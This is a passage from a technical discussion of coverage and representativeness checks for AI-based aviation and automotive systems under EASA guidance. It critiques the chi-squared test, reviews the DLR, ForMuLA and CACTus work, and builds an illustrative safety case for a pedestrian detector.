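EASA requires data sets to be both complete and representative. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) assess how representative the data from VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart are. For each input, they specify how often each range of values should occur, then measure how far the data depart from those frequencies.

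The usual tool, and one that EASA suggests, is the chi-squared test. If pₖ is the expected share of bin k, qₖ the observed share and n the number of rows, the test statistic is

χ² = n × Σ (qₖ − pₖ)² / pₖ

Because the formula for χ² multiplies by n, the number of rows, the test can reject a large data set over a difference too small to matter. Suppose half of all use is at night, but 50.2% of the rows were recorded at night. With 1,000 rows, χ² is 0.016 and the data pass, but with 1.97 million rows, χ² is about 32 and they fail. Stefani and colleagues found that the test rejected even the time to closest approach, whose distribution was almost exactly as expected.

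They replaced it with two measures of the size of the difference. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), which takes out the effect of the number of rows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ)

and is especially sensitive to conditions that are common in use but rare in the data. If half of use is at night and only 10% of the data are, the divergence is 0.51. The study counts 0.5 or more as a failure and less than 0.15 as good. For V, the corresponding limits are 0.4 and 0.2. These are rules of thumb that the study proposes, and EASA sets no such limits. Some of the results were:

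| Input | Expected distribution | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Relative altitude | normal | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own vertical rate | normal | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Relative heading (horizontal system) | uniform | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 |

The altitude data fill 90% of the bins but fail on divergence, because most of them lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude and the expected distribution is much wider. The researchers assumed that distribution rather than measuring it, and they concede that real encounters probably cluster near small altitude differences too. The failure may therefore result from a wrong assumption.

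The V column doesn't fit the published formula. A V of 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of no more than 3.3. With 100 bins, the test rejects only above about 123, so it would have accepted the input that the study uses to show that it rejects everything. The figures make sense if the calculation also divided by the square root of 99, one less than the number of bins. If it did so throughout, the V values for inputs with 100 bins are about ten times too small for the study's thresholds, and relative altitude goes from "good" to "fail". The argument against the chi-squared test would still stand. The test is also suspect here because it assumes independent rows, and consecutive rows from one simulated flight are far from independent.

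### One input at a time

The larger limitation is that the study compares each input separately, and leaves combinations to the completeness check. Even together, the two checks can miss a serious imbalance. Suppose half of a pedestrian detector's use is at night, half is in rain, and the two are unrelated, so that each combination makes up a quarter of use. A company collects 1,000 pictures:

| | Dry | Rain | Total |
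|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 499 | 1 | 500 |
| Night | 1 | 499 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Half of the test pictures were taken at night and half show rain, as in use, so the test set is perfectly representative on each factor separately. All four combinations are present, so pairwise coverage is 100%. Yet dry nights and rainy days, which make up half of all use, have one picture each. Comparing the frequencies of pairs in the test set with those in use would reveal this.

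Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness, because they expect data added to correct the distribution to change the mixture of combinations and so invalidate an earlier completeness check. But adding data cannot remove a combination that is already present, whereas adding data for missing combinations does change the distribution, so the representativeness check seems to be the one that later additions could invalidate. A developer could check completeness first, or keep separate data sets for the two checks.

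The two DLR studies also haven't been combined on one ODD. The completeness study allows altitude differences of up to 1,500 feet and times of up to 60 seconds, while the representativeness study uses 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. Neither study claims to have shown that the system is safe, and both describe their data as a demonstration of the method.

### ForMuLA and CACTus

EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, had already tried both checks in a 2023 report, ForMuLA. The report's example model predicts how much longer a part will last. According to the DLR completeness study, the project divided the ODD into subspaces and checked that each contained enough examples. It demonstrated the check only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by eye, and did not specify how small the subspaces should be.

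To check representativeness, ForMuLA compared the durations of flight phases with expected distributions, mainly using the chi-squared test. Stefani and colleagues report that the test sometimes rejected data that looked right, and that it was less reliable when bins had few or no expected examples. ForMuLA therefore had trouble with too little data, unlike DLR, which had too much.

CACTus, a framework that Diemert, Casey and Robertson presented in 2023, is closer to ordinary combinatorial testing. It models the ODD as a set of factors and values, then uses combinatorial testing and expert judgement to produce a manageable set of scenarios. DLR objects that it doesn't measure how well those scenarios represent actual use. Any covering array has this limitation, which matters only if somebody uses the results to estimate a failure rate.

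Published safety cases that cite metamorphic results are hard to find. This may be because assessors have no standard way to use a violation rate, since EASA's stability objective lets the applicant choose both the metric and the limit.

### When the ODD itself is incomplete

All of these methods measure coverage of the ODD as written. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) notes that descriptions of complex ODDs are often incomplete, because experts write them early in development and can't foresee how all the conditions interact. A test set can therefore cover 100% of the description and still leave out conditions the system will meet.

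Their remedy is to derive the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded point gets a bell-shaped function that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 further away. If these functions have the values α₁, α₂ and so on at a new point, its affinity to the ODD is

1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

A point belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if its affinity reaches a chosen threshold. Two nearby recordings with values of 0.6 each give a combined affinity of 0.84, so several moderately close recordings can place a point inside the ODD even if none would alone.

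Deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from data can capture relationships that no expert thought to write down, but it misses conditions that nobody recorded and creates a risk of circular reasoning. If a company derives the ODD from a set of pictures and then uses the same pictures to show that it has covered the ODD, the coverage will be high whatever the pictures contain. The test data should come from a different source, and experts should still review the ODD for missing conditions, as EASA expects in any case.

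### Is coverage a measure of adequate testing?

Researchers at NIST have suggested that input coverage may be the only available measure of test adequacy for components such as neural networks. The suggestion has some merit, since code coverage and neuron coverage have both performed poorly. Input coverage at least refers to conditions that an assessor can understand and question, and it shows a developer which combinations still need testing.

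Stefani and colleagues, who use coverage themselves, object that covering a bin shows that somebody tested the region, not that the model behaves correctly there. They cite an older model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Coverage addresses only the first condition. They also note that the network may represent inputs far apart in the ODD almost identically and inputs close together quite differently.

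These positions are compatible if adequacy means only that the tests were varied enough. Low coverage is then a good reason to reject a test campaign, but high coverage is a much weaker reason to accept one. For example, the 1.97 million rows of VerticalCAS data never reached 97% of states, which is a good reason to reject them as a test set. In the experiment with rotated digits, the model was often wrong even on fully covered pictures.

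Besides coverage, an assessor can ask how many independent tests were run in each condition and how high a failure rate those tests could have missed. Stefani and colleagues suggest planting faults in the system and checking whether the tests detect them. Both approaches measure how likely the tests are to reveal a problem, which coverage does not. They take more work, and the first needs labels, but a developer seeking approval to deploy a system should expect to do that work.

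### An argument for the pedestrian detector

A fragment of a safety case shows where each kind of evidence fits. Suppose the pedestrian detector's ODD has the three factors used before, light, weather and distance, with three values each. The company wants to claim that, throughout this ODD, the detector misses fewer than 10% of visible pedestrians in single pictures, and that ordinary camera noise seldom makes it lose one. The numbers are invented:

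| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The test pictures cover the ODD | All 27 combinations occur, each in 200 independent pictures | The three factors are the ones that matter, and the values are narrow enough | Misses that cluster around an unlisted condition, such as umbrellas |
| B. The miss rate is below 10% in every combination | At most 8 misses in each set of 200 labelled pictures | The labels are right, and the pictures are typical of their combination | Rainy night pictures that all come from two evenings on one street |
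| C. Camera noise seldom removes a detection | Noise removed 1% of detections in 20,000 unlabelled road pictures | The added noise matches the car's own camera, and people remain visible | Stronger noise in service, or an audit showing that many of the "pedestrians" were signposts |

Combinatorial testing supplies the evidence for A. With only three factors, the company can test all 27 combinations, so it sees rainy nights at more than one distance. With ten factors, it could not test every combination and would have to make a weaker claim about pairs or 3-way combinations.

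B needs labels, which neither combinatorial nor metamorphic testing supplies. If the true miss rate in some combination were 10% or more, the probability of seeing eight misses or fewer in 200 pictures would be at most 0.14%. Across all 27 combinations, the probability of wrongly accepting the detector is therefore below 4%. The test is demanding, because a detector that missed 4% of pedestrians in every combination would almost certainly exceed eight misses in at least one of them, while a detector that missed 1% would almost certainly pass.

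C comes from metamorphic testing. It adds evidence from ordinary streets, which are more varied than the 5,400 labelled pictures, but it covers only pedestrians the detector had already found. If an assessor wants the miss rate under noise, the company can add noise to the labelled pictures, keep the labels and count the misses again.

Some discoveries would damage only part of the argument. If the rainy night pictures turn out to come from only two evenings, A and B fail for rainy nights, and the company can collect more pictures or exclude rainy nights from the ODD. A cluster of misses involving umbrellas would do more damage, because it undermines the claim that the 27 combinations cover the ODD. The company would have to add umbrellas as a factor and fill in the new combinations.

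Retraining affects B and C most directly, since both describe the old model. EASA warns that going back to training after a poor test result may invalidate the test data, because the developers have used them to improve the model. The company may then need another 5,400 labelled test pictures. EASA also expects applicants to repeat the final checks on data and coverage, including DM-08 and LM-16, when they move an approved model to a new location, give it a new function, or change its development software or the hardware that runs it.

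The next step in the safety case would be to connect this claim to the car. That requires video sequences, tests of the complete braking system, data on how often each condition occurs, and an argument about what happens when the detector fails.
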